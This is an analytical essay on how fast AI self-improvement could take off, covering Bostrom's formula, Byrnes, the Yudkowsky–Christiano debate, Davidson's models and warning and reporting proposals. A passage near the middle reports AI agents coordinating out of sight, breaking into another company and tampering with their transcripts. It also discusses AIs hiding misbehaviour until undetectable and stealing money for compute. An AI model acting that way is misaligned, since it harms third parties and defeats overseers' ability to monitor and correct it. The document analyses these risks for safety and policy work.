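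Some critics think there is little room for improvement. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* includes the objection that brains are already fairly efficient and that intelligence uses computing power in predictable ways. One reader replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out humans becoming much more capable than other animals. Another reader expected software to improve about a hundredfold over six to twelve months before slow, expensive hardware limited further gains. That is far less than the ten-thousandfold gain within days in some foom scenarios, but institutions would still have little time to respond.

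### Bostrom's formula and crossover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the dispute into a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6* lists Bostrom's estimates of recalcitrance for different routes to greater intelligence. Better diet and public health soon run into steeply diminishing returns. Organisations are hard to improve, since the world puts enormous effort into them yet becomes only a couple of per cent more productive a year. Hardware may have low recalcitrance, because a project can buy more of it. The recalcitrance of AI software is hard to judge, but it could be very low if only one last insight is missing.

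The effort to improve an AI system comes partly from people and partly from the system. Crossover is the point at which the system starts to contribute more than people do. If the system supplies 1% of the effort, doubling its ability adds only 1% to the total. If it supplies half, doubling its ability adds 50%, and at 90% it adds 90%. The same improvement therefore adds much more to the total effort after crossover than before it.

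Growth after crossover depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the system then does all the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. Let *I* and recalcitrance both equal 1 at crossover, with time measured in years. The table shows three ways recalcitrance might change.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Solution | *I* after 6 months | *I* after 1 year | *I* after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
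| Rises in proportion to *I* | d*I*/d*t* = 1 | 1 + *t* | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Stays constant | d*I*/d*t* = *I* | e^*t* | 1.65 | 2.72 | 148 |
| Falls in inverse proportion to *I* | d*I*/d*t* = *I*² | 1/(1 − *t*) | 2 | infinite | none |

With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially. It doubles about every eight months and takes almost seven years to grow a thousandfold. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The formula gives infinite intelligence at the end of the first year, and a thousand times the starting level about nine hours earlier. Physical limits or practical delays would stop any real system before it reached infinity. All three cases start at the same speed, so an observer at crossover could not tell them apart by the rate of progress alone.

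The formula supports part of Yudkowsky's keyhole argument, because exponential growth requires exactly constant recalcitrance and there is no obvious reason to expect that. But a small departure from constant recalcitrance need not lead to a stall or an explosion. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, intelligence grows as (1 + *t*/2)², which reaches 36 times its starting level after ten years and keeps rising. The range of gentle outcomes is therefore wider than the word "keyhole" suggests.

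Katja Grace, who compiled *Superintelligence 6*, sets out Bostrom's argument in ten steps, including assumptions he appears to need but does not state. The argument depends mostly on two of these steps. The first, which Grace thinks is the most controversial of the ten, is that when AI reaches human level, either crossover is already close or the effort is so large relative to recalcitrance that growth will be explosive anyway. The second is that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence, which excludes the top row of the table.

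Bostrom expects human-level AI to attract much more interest and money, but that does not establish either assumption. As a commenter on the guide points out, projects often attract more effort without outgrowing the rest of the world. More money may not even bring faster progress. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, but Grace found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and several measures of progress. This is a single example, but it is the only historical test in the guide.

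There is also no agreed unit of intelligence. A commenter asks whether a computer that finds twice as many square roots in the same time is twice as intelligent. The shape of the growth curve depends on the scale used, since if *I* grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. The equations show what would follow from a given pattern of recalcitrance, but no one can say which pattern holds until the growth models use measurable quantities in place of "intelligence".

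### What existing computers could do with a new design

A hardware overhang could make AI improve suddenly. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and needs 10,000 of them to run one AI that matches a human researcher in ability and speed. The company can run ten such AIs. If someone then finds a design that needs only ten chips, the company can run 10,000 AIs on the machines it already has. Running all 168 hours of the week, they would do as much work as 42,000 people working 40 hours each.

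If the work divides well among chips, the company could instead give each of 100 AIs a thousand chips and run them at a hundred times human speed. Each would do a year of human thinking in less than four days. The total amount of thinking is the same as before, but faster AIs are more useful when each step depends on the result of the last one.

Yudkowsky thinks the possible gain in speed is very large. *Hard Takeoff* compares a processor that runs at two billion cycles a second with neurons that fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of twenty million. The ratio is not a forecast of how much faster an AI would think, because a brain has billions of neurons working at once. Yudkowsky suspects that much of this parallel work only compensates for slow neurons, and that a well-designed program could do without it. A reader flatly disagreed, and neither proposed a way to test the claim.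 Yudkowsky's other comparison does not depend on a theory of the brain. Evolution took five million years to make hominid brains five times as large, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

Grace's guide includes the good objection that developers would probably have used up the overhang on the way to human level. If extra hardware is cheap and can make up for poor software, they would already be using a lot of it. One participant suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use the extra resources at all, but admitted that the sudden change in ability would then need an explanation. Another reply is that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more computers. That would help a few people in a basement much more than a large government project.

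The objection is strong if one kind of system improves gradually, because companies that already use every chip they can get will not find many idle ones when their next model is slightly more efficient. It is weaker if a new design needs a thousandth of the hardware, since those companies could switch their chips from the old systems to the new one.

### Byrnes's brain in a box

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and how the brain works, expects such a design. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a small group that finds a new kind of AI and takes it from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, or perhaps within a single training run. Byrnes believes that large language models will never become superintelligent because they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He takes the human brain as proof that such a core exists. Like some others, he thinks the whole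 cortex runs a single learning algorithm. The brain's design fits in a small genome and differs little from a chimpanzee's, yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets.

This scenario requires very little computing power or research. Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and even train it. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10^22. Once the method could do anything impressive, superintelligence would be at most about thirty person-years of research away. Byrnes estimates that *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap.

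In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low all the way from the first impressive result to superintelligence, so the takeoff would be sudden even without any increase in effort. Self-improvement would only shorten its last part. Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky on this point, because he thinks the critical part is already over by the time an AI is excellent at AI research. His argument also doesn't depend on premise 1, since human researchers would make the decisive improvements.

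Although humans take decades to grow up, Byrnes expects a brain-like machine to train from random settings to adult human level in a couple of weeks. The machine could take each step faster, learn from many experiences in parallel and waste less time, for a combined speed-up of a hundredfold or more. At a hundred times human speed, twenty years would take about ten weeks, so a two-week training run needs a speed-up of about five hundred. His hardware estimates roughly allow for this. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, data-centre chips that can each do about 10^15 operations a second. At full use, ten would complete 2 × 10^22 operations in 23 days.

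If the first version trained more slowly, Byrnes thinks researchers would spend a few months speeding it up rather than wait a year for a result. They would probably do this early, while the method still looked irrelevant. They would still have to solve the training problem, but during the prologue, which is not short. Byrnes says people have already spent decades and billions of dollars looking for such a method, and he guesses it is 5 to 25 years away.

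Byrnes expects so little warning because a brain-like AI would not start by imitating people. Language models became useful early because they learn from human text, but he thinks this also limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in board games. By the time it could do anything that language models could not, its developers would have almost finished building it.

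Byrnes argues that such a powerful method could exist even though nobody has found it. His main argument is again the cortex, which he takes as proof that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered. He adds that useful ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, though he concedes that this is rare for technologies that promise enormous profits.

A more damaging objection, from a commenter under the essay, is that researchers will have weaker and less efficient versions of the method before they have the complete one. They will combine these with language models and run them on the largest clusters they can get. The commenter expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger machine more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

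The commenter also questions how quickly AlphaZero passed through the human range. By the commenter's estimate, going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. That distance is about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability. For AI in general, the commenter expects each tenfold increase in computing power to add only 1.2 standard deviations, so the same distance would take about 38,000 times as much computing power. A project that started with ten chips would need 380,000 to cover it with the same training time.

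Byrnes replies that anyone who expects smooth progress has to name something that would hold a promising system back through hundreds of person-years of research. The commenter points to inefficiency, because the first version that works might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers would need time to remove that excess. This bottleneck is plausible and matches the experience with language models. Byrnes argued in a July 2026 addition that the record of gradual efficiency gains comes from the way language models depend on data and computing power, and would not carry over to a brain-like system, though nobody can check this until someone builds one.

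### No prologue, a short prologue and an unseen one

The arguments for a sudden takeoff contain three separate claims about the prologue, which are often treated as one.

The boldest argument is that AI needs no prologue, because a weak program could start rewriting itself straight away. A commenter on Grace's guide suggested that the first good program for optimising algorithms could run on its own source code without knowing anything about the wider world. But a program that makes code run faster would, when applied to itself, find the same improvements sooner, not necessarily find better ones. The best objection is Yudkowsky's own account in *Hard Takeoff*, which holds that an AI needs to be able to rewrite a standard AI textbook, as well as its own code, before the real explosion begins, and that this ability would probably arrive at around human level.

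Others allow for a prologue but expect it to be short. They argue that computers are already fast enough and only an insight is missing. But people have been looking for that insight since the 1950s. Defenders can still call the prologue short if they start counting late, as Byrnes does when he counts at most two years from when the new method seems irrelevant. That leaves out the search for the method, and nobody knows how long the search will take.

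The claim that the prologue is long but outsiders see no progress is harder to refute. In an example from *Hard Takeoff*, an AI running on a thousand processors is still improving itself, but it would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned, so to everyone else it seems to have stopped. It then rents or hijacks ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if it improves only ten times as fast as a result, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement applies to all the new hardware. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* makes a similar point with Fermi's reactor, where raising the multiplication factor *k* from 0.9994 to 1.0006 turns a chain reaction that dies out into one that grows exponentially.

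In the 2008 debate, the economist James Miller gave a reason to expect plenty of notice. He assumed that somebody would build the first human-level AI as soon as it became barely affordable. In his example, a group with $300 million rents about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours and gets a machine that thinks at a tenth of human speed. The machine is useless as a worker, but everyone can see that its successors will be cheaper, and governments spend trillions of dollars on the technology years before it dominates the economy. Byrnes avoids this objection only by assuming that his method needs so little hardware that its developers don't need investors or customers.

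Even Fermi's reactor gave plenty of warning to anyone watching the instruments. Below the threshold, each neutron starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, including the first. That is 2 neutrons when *k* is 0.5, 100 when it is 0.99, and almost 1,700 when it is 0.9994. This is why the neutron level settled higher each time the team pulled the rod out farther. If AI research behaves at all like this, the uplift from AI should grow conspicuously before the process can sustain itself, at least for people inside the companies who measure it. A method that stays useless until its last component is in place would give no such signal.

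## Whether self-improvement starts at a threshold or builds up gradually

Premise 2 of the slow-prologue argument is that AI systems do little to speed up AI research until they are competent researchers. If that is wrong, research will noticeably speed up long before AI can do all of it, and the prologue will end gradually rather than abruptly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual build-up in a 2018 essay. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage, and the two later argued about it in a long online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

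### Christiano's case for a gradual build-up

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would change the world almost as much. He reasons that if a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could only transform the world, and collecting the profits in the meantime.

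Paul Christiano argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his prediction that AI will speed up AI development slightly, then significantly, then radically.

In the chat, Christiano also considered how fast AI would be improving when it overtakes human researchers. If people double the ability of AI systems every year, and AI's own contribution grows from near zero, then AI working alone would also need about a year to double its ability when the two contributions become equal. Christiano asked why anyone should expect AI to overtake people only when it can double its ability in ten seconds. Progress speeds up after that point. In his illustration, AI makes the whole field twice as fast, then doubles its speed again after six months,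 and again after another three. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ...). So even a gradual build-up could end in a takeoff that lasts only a year from the first doubling of research speed.

Christiano defines a slow takeoff by a testable prediction, which is that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year, and over eight years before it doubles in two. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so people would live through several years of unprecedented growth before the explosive stage. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about a third, according to the Astral Codex Ten summary.

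### How far Yudkowsky's replies reach

Yudkowsky expects world output to grow at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He grants that the final system will have precursors but doesn't think they must have much effect. The almost critical nuclear pile that existed an hour before the first critical one produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than the final plane. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have less than 95% of the final system's ability. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI techniques but played far better than the trend in Go programs suggested.

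These examples show that a system can have most of the parts without most of the ability. But Christiano's argument doesn't assume otherwise, and he said in the chat that he has no strong view about systems "containing 90% of the technology". He claims that earlier systems could do practically the same things. If one system can improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could already have done so in a month. He attributes AlphaGo's lead to the money behind it. Lone programmers had written many of the earlier Go programs, and a large laboratory then gained a few years' progress on them. In an industry that already spends heavily, other people will have found such easy gains. Christiano added that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in one year.

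When Christiano described trillions of dollars flowing into AI before takeoff, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Investment has since come much closer to what Christiano described. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the leading AI companies are spending a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This spending makes an AlphaGo-style jump less likely for the kind of system the companies are building, but it has little effect on the chance of a jump from a method that nobody is funding, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects.

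Yudkowsky also returns to the chimpanzee as a precursor that had little effect. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill in science or technology, so a simple change could improve it enormously. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful. The Astral Codex Ten summary compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales jump overnight once it sets one up, but few companies would go years without one. Yudkowsky replies that humans still show how much a small change to a design can achieve, whoever is looking for it. That is right, but the example can't show whether people who test every version for usefulness would miss all the partly useful versions along the way.

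Regulation could also keep useful AI out of the economy. Yudkowsky points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. This is a good objection to Christiano's test, because output could stay on trend while AI became very capable. But it does little against his argument about research, since a company can let AI write its training code without permission to sell anything.

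Even without regulation, world output would be an insensitive measure of AI progress. If AI made half of a fixed basket of goods, by cost, ten times cheaper, the basket would cost 55% of what it did before. If AI made the same half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would still cost just over 50%. The second AI would be vastly better at what it does, but the statistics would be nearly the same.

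On self-improvement itself, Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops do not behave as Christiano assumes. He uses the reactor comparison again, with multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, a thousand neutrons fall to none at 0.999 and grow to about 22 million at 1.001. The example refutes any general rule that small changes in a design have small effects. After a hundred rounds, however, the numbers are only 905 and 1,105. A hundred rounds take a tiny fraction of a second in uranium, but if one round of AI improvement took a week, a hundred would take almost two years.

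Another problem with the comparison, according to the Astral Codex Ten summary, is that AI research has no equivalent of neutrons dying away. When an AI makes a program more efficient, the gain lasts, and human researchers keep adding their own improvements. So an AI that could not sustain the process by itself would still speed up the field.

Yudkowsky also compared timescales. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being just able to build AI, and 10,000 years is a very short time in evolution. By analogy, he suggested, a mediocre self-improving AI might come only a month before a great one. The analogy works only if AI outpaces human researchers as dramatically as human culture outpaced evolution, which Christiano disputes.

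A last reply is that an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its ability grew smoothly. According to Yudkowsky, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would not act, because it would not want to get caught, while an AI certain of hiding everything would. But AI systems have since misbehaved before they could hide it. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were supposed to take cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. People found out, so there was a warning. A more capable system might still wait until it could hide everything, leaving no earlier misbehaviour to detect.

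### Whether weaker systems can do part of the research

A defender of the threshold can keep premise 2 only by claiming either that no AI can do a substantial part of AI research without being able to do all of it, or that AI goes from doing part of it to doing all of it within days. The Astral Codex Ten summary gives reasons to doubt both. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so some levels of ability must allow someone to do two-thirds of the research but not the rest. And OpenAI's early coding assistant, Codex, probably made AI research a little easier, but superintelligence did not follow within days.

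Events have borne this out. Chan and colleagues report that by August 2026, Anthropic's systems were completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a weak AI "does nothing" for its own improvement no longer describes existing systems. The speed of the rise fits Christiano's view less well, since such a large increase in five months doesn't leave much time between levels.

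Partial contributions need not lead to a fast takeoff. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the Interconnects website, argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to one, even though AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs.

The gradual view also depends on which quantity is supposed to grow smoothly. One commenter on the Astral Codex Ten debate noted that the GPT series mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Another, Gwern, replied that nobody could have predicted GPT-3's new abilities from the perplexity scores. A model might be useless at one score and impressive at a slightly better one. Yudkowsky complained that gradualists point to a smooth line while the abilities people care about jump. Christiano offered to make gradualist predictions about money, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky liked. The speed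 of AI research is the quantity that matters for the slow prologue, and the argument about perplexity doesn't settle whether that jumps.

### Davidson's 2023 model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) quantifies the gradual view. In its model, AI's ability depends on "effective compute", which is the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. The takeoff lasts as long as developers take to increase effective compute by that factor.

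Davidson first estimated how long the takeoff would last if spending grew but people still did all the research. A simple calculation gave eight years, and a more detailed one gave twelve. He then let AI take over a growing share of software research, chip research and the rest of the economy, which cut the twelve years to about five. When he ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. He expected clearly superhuman AI less than a year after the takeoff ended, because software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year and AIs that could do everything a human researcher does would multiply the research effort more than tenfold.

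The median doubling times from these runs show how the acceleration would look to people living through it.

| Years before AI can do all cognitive tasks | Software efficiency doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

In the model, software progress speeds up by only about a fifth between ten and five years before the end, but sixfold between two years and one year before it. The model contains no sudden breakthrough to account for this.

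The last column also shows that Christiano's test is stricter than it looks. A rough interpolation between these figures suggests that world output grows by about 80% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, just short of a doubling. The exact number is unreliable because the figures are medians for separate dates and don't account for delays in putting AI to use. But a takeoff can be gradual at every step and still fail the test if the four-year interval must end before the one-year doubling starts.

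Davidson's model is now mostly of historical interest. Its median date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043, whereas Chan and colleagues think that full automation of AI research within the next few years "should be taken seriously". The model also couldn't settle the argument with Yudkowsky, because it assumes that AI's abilities improve continuously with research effort. Davidson separately gave a probability of about 6% to a large jump around the human range. But the model did show that someone can accept all of Christiano's assumptions about continuity and still get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them in three years.

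### Why steady automation can look slow and then turn steep

A much simpler formula produces the same pattern. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised for machines with many processors, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has taken over, measured by the time they used to take, and *s* is how many times faster AI does them, then

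speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks in a research project and works *s* times as fast as people, who do the rest at the old pace, the project takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of the time it used to take. The speed-up is 1 divided by that fraction. Suppose AI works 20 times as fast as people. When it does half the tasks, a project takes 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525 of the old time, so research goes about 1.9 times as fast. The speed-up is 6.9 when AI does 90% of the tasks and 16.8 when it does 99%.

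Once AI does half the work, making it faster would hardly help. Even if it finished its half instantly, the overall speed-up would only rise from 1.9 to 2, because people would still need as long as before for the other half. Taking over more tasks increases the speed-up far more than doing the same tasks faster, and the increase is largest when few tasks are left for people.

If AI takes over another tenth of the original work each year, the first five years bring a little under seven years' worth of progress at the old pace, which people could easily attribute to a good run of ideas. The tenth year alone brings about eleven years' worth, even though the rate of automation hasn't changed.

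In reality, faster research would also bring the next round of automation sooner. The table's last column assumes the rate of automation starts at a tenth of the work per year and rises in proportion to the speed-up.

| Share automated (*f*) | Speed-up (*s* = 20) | Years to get there at a steady rate | Years to get there if research speeds up automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
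| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 9 | 5.15 |
| 0.99 | 16.8 | 9.9 | 5.24 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 5.25 |

With this feedback, full automation takes a little over five years instead of ten. The first half of the work takes almost four of those years, and the last tenth takes five weeks. Davidson's far more elaborate simulation gave a similar overall result, with automation shortening the takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

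On these figures, premise 2 is roughly right early on but badly wrong later. An AI that does a tenth of the work speeds research up by about 10%, which is hard to detect, while one that does three-quarters of the work more than triples the pace. No particular level of competence separates the two periods.

Amdahl's law assumes that AI and people take turns, and that abundant work on one task can't make up for scarce work on another. Davidson relaxed both assumptions. When people move to the remaining tasks, the gain is at least the one Newman calculated, 1/(1 − *x*) for an automated share *x*. With unlimited AI labour, Davidson's best guess was that the gain could be as much as 1/(1 − *x*)³, which is eightfold when half the work is automated. A laboratory short of good judgement about which experiment to run, for instance, might make up for it by having AI prepare all the candidates. On this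 view, Amdahl's law underestimates the gains in the middle of the build-up, so the uplift would become obvious sooner.

The formula also omits several things that could slow progress: experiments that take a fixed time to run, a shortage of chips, and ideas that become harder to find. It treats the list of tasks as fixed, though handing work to AI creates the new task of checking it. Most importantly, *f* may not keep rising. If a tenth of research could not be automated, the speed-up could never exceed tenfold, however good AI became at everything else. Chan and colleagues cite a mathematical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

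### Who would see it coming

A gradual build-up gives warning only to people who can measure it, and most of them work for AI companies. The companies use their strongest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, conclude that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside noticing. They also think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it happens almost entirely on computers, success is often easy to measure, the companies have unmatched data on how they do it, and whoever automates it gains a large advantage over competitors. If they are right, anyone waiting for the economic growth in Christiano's test may see it only after the research has sped up, or not at all.

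Public releases are not much better as a signal, because research speed lags behind automation. By Amdahl's law, a rise in *f* from 0.01 to 0.26 would make research only about a third faster if AI does its share 20 times as fast. Someone judging by the pace of new products could easily miss a speedup of that size. Anthropic's 26% is a share of current work and may not correspond exactly to *f*. The share of work that AI does would show the change earlier, but outsiders know it only if a company publishes it.

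A delay in informing the public would shorten its warning. In the version of the example with feedback, AI does three-quarters of the research about five months before it does all of it. If the public learned of the three-quarters milestone six months late, AI would already be doing all of the research. Someone inside the company who had noticed the first doubling of research speed would have had well over a year of warning.

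According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either do not properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify which figures to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but unevenly. Chan and colleagues propose that companies send standard reports to governments and independent auditors. To help detect an explosion as it starts, companies would report what fraction of research contributions comes from AI and how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient. To help judge in advance whether one is likely, they would report how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. The reports would also cover incidents involving internal AI systems and how companies decide to give those systems a wider role.

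Reports go out of date quickly when progress is fastest, which strengthens the case for another of the paper's suggestions, that auditors or supervisors could work inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has resident inspectors at power plants. Inspectors at AI companies would still have to decide what counts as the beginning of an intelligence explosion, which is, by the paper's own account, hard to define precisely enough to measure.

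A warning is also of little use if governments start preparing only after it arrives. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, but the time from an unmistakable signal to full automation might be a year or less. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare safeguards in advance and put them into effect as evidence comes in. The options include safety requirements that companies must meet before they continue developing or deploying AI, and limits on how much AI's capabilities may grow in a given period.

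The effect of such limits would depend heavily on how they work. Christiano conceded in the chat that a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI in AI research, or are unable to, and then one day start. Human researchers would have kept improving AI in the meantime, so all the help it could have given along the way would arrive at once. A rule that only kept AI out of AI research could therefore create the threshold Yudkowsky expects, whereas a limit on the growth of capabilities would keep that unused potential from building up.

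## How retraining time limits the speed of self-improvement

Premise 4 of the slow-prologue argument holds that the self-improvement loop runs fast once an AI system is competent at AI research. The loop's speed depends partly on how long each round takes, and each round includes applying a discovery as well as making it. When a researcher, human or AI, finds a better way to train models, the systems doing the research become no more capable until someone uses the method to train a new system or modify an existing one.

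A hypothetical company shows how much training time can matter. Its AI researchers take nine months to design a successor and three months to train it, and each successor does research twice as fast as the system before it. If training always takes three months, the rounds last 12 months, 7.5, 5.25, 4.1 and so on, and no round can be shorter than three months. If training time also halves each round, the rounds last 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and infinitely many fit into 24 months. With fixed training time, the company would have only two successors by then.

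In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that models of self-improvement have neglected the generation time, which is the time it takes to complete one self-improvement loop. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The chain reaction in Fermi's reactor grew slowly because its generation time was long.

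### From chip factories to prompts

AI could improve its successors in many ways, some of which take far longer than others. Ord's examples include better tools for making chips, better chip designs for existing factories, and better pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. An AI could also fine-tune its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or rewrite its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Designing a successor to EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades. Designing better pretraining takes months, and a better scaffold can take seconds.

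Ord thinks the shortest loop, in which an agent keeps redesigning its own scaffold, would soon stop producing improvements, because a scaffold is a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. The agent may improve for a while, but the model inside it stays the same. A loop that has to wait for a new generation of chip-making machines can't produce a takeoff within months. Model training is therefore the step that matters most for a fast takeoff.

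Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, estimates in a March 2025 research note that a state-of-the-art system takes about three months to train (Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). Most of that time goes into pretraining. Post-training, the later stage that hones particular skills and shapes behaviour, has usually been much quicker. That may not last, because developers were already making post-training longer and relying on it more for new capabilities, as Daniel Eth and Davidson observe in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

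Anthropic writes that future versions of its model Claude "could be continuously improved by Claude itself". With present methods, these improvements would require one training run after another, with a wait for each run to finish.

### Davidson's two estimates

In his note, Davidson asks whether the need to retrain would stop a software intelligence explosion or only slow it. In such an explosion, better algorithms and data alone make AI progress accelerate while the number of chips stays fixed. He answers in two ways that give very different numbers.

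The simpler calculation starts with the number of times software must double in efficiency before the pace of software progress itself doubles. Davidson's median estimate, based on a model of how quickly research gets harder, is about five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten. This estimate ignores retraining. To double the pace of the whole loop, developers must also halve the length of a training run. They can do this by using a doubling in training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. So five doublings go into better models, which do research twice as fast, and a sixth goes into shorter runs.

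With six doublings instead of five, the acceleration takes a fifth longer. Retraining matters much more in extreme scenarios. If software needed to double only once for the pace to double, retraining would raise that to two doublings, and the acceleration would take twice as long. The calculation exaggerates the delay by treating research and training as consecutive steps. It also assumes that developers can halve training time by using more chips. If they can't, Davidson says, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

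The other estimate comes from a toy model in a spreadsheet. In the model, a company has just spent 100 days and 10^29 computing operations training an AI that can do all AI research. Software then improves about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025, doubling roughly every month. From then on, the company uses half of its training chips to look for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the AI with the algorithms found so far.

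Progress is slow at first because the new training is small compared with the 100 days of training the AI already has. After 60 days, each training operation is as effective as four of the original ones, but the AI's total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold. It has grown 2.5-fold after 100 days and 13-fold after 200. For comparison, Davidson runs the same model with every improvement taking effect immediately. In both versions he counts the months until capability becomes infinite, which stands in for whatever limit a real explosion would reach.

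| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months with no retraining | Months with retraining, 30-day first run | Months with retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson's main comparison, 16 months instead of 5, assumes three doublings, which is more explosive than his median of about five. The row closest to his median gives 27 months instead of 8. In both cases, a 100-day first run makes the explosion take more than three times as long, and a 30-day run makes it take about twice as long. In the simpler calculation, it took a fifth longer.

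The simpler calculation and the toy model disagree because they start from different training times. In the simpler calculation, developers have been shortening their training runs as progress sped up, so runs are already short by the time software is improving ten times as fast. In the toy model, runs still take 100 days when progress reaches that pace. Davidson therefore thinks the toy model fits a sudden, unexpected automation of AI research and the simpler calculation fits a gradual one. The 30-day results support this, since they lie between the two.

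This is a problem for the slow-prologue argument. If premise 2 is right and AI hardly speeds up research until it is competent, companies have little reason to shorten their training runs in advance, so runs would still take months when the first competent system arrives. With returns near Davidson's median, the explosion would then last more than two years, which is slower than the hard takeoff that defenders of premise 4 usually have in mind. If AI instead speeds up research gradually, as Christiano expects, most of the delay from retraining would be gone by the time AI does all the work, and the explosion would be faster.

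Takeoff could still be sudden from start to finish despite retraining time. In the most explosive row, the model reaches infinity in under five months even with a 100-day training run, and AI would far surpass human ability before then. Retraining time also matters little if the decisive system trains quickly, as Byrnes expects of a brain-like AI.

### When growth can reach infinity

Growth that would reach infinity at a definite date is worth distinguishing from other kinds because it may describe a real explosion well until it hits some limit, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite capability. Ord shows that such growth is harder to get than the usual models suggest.

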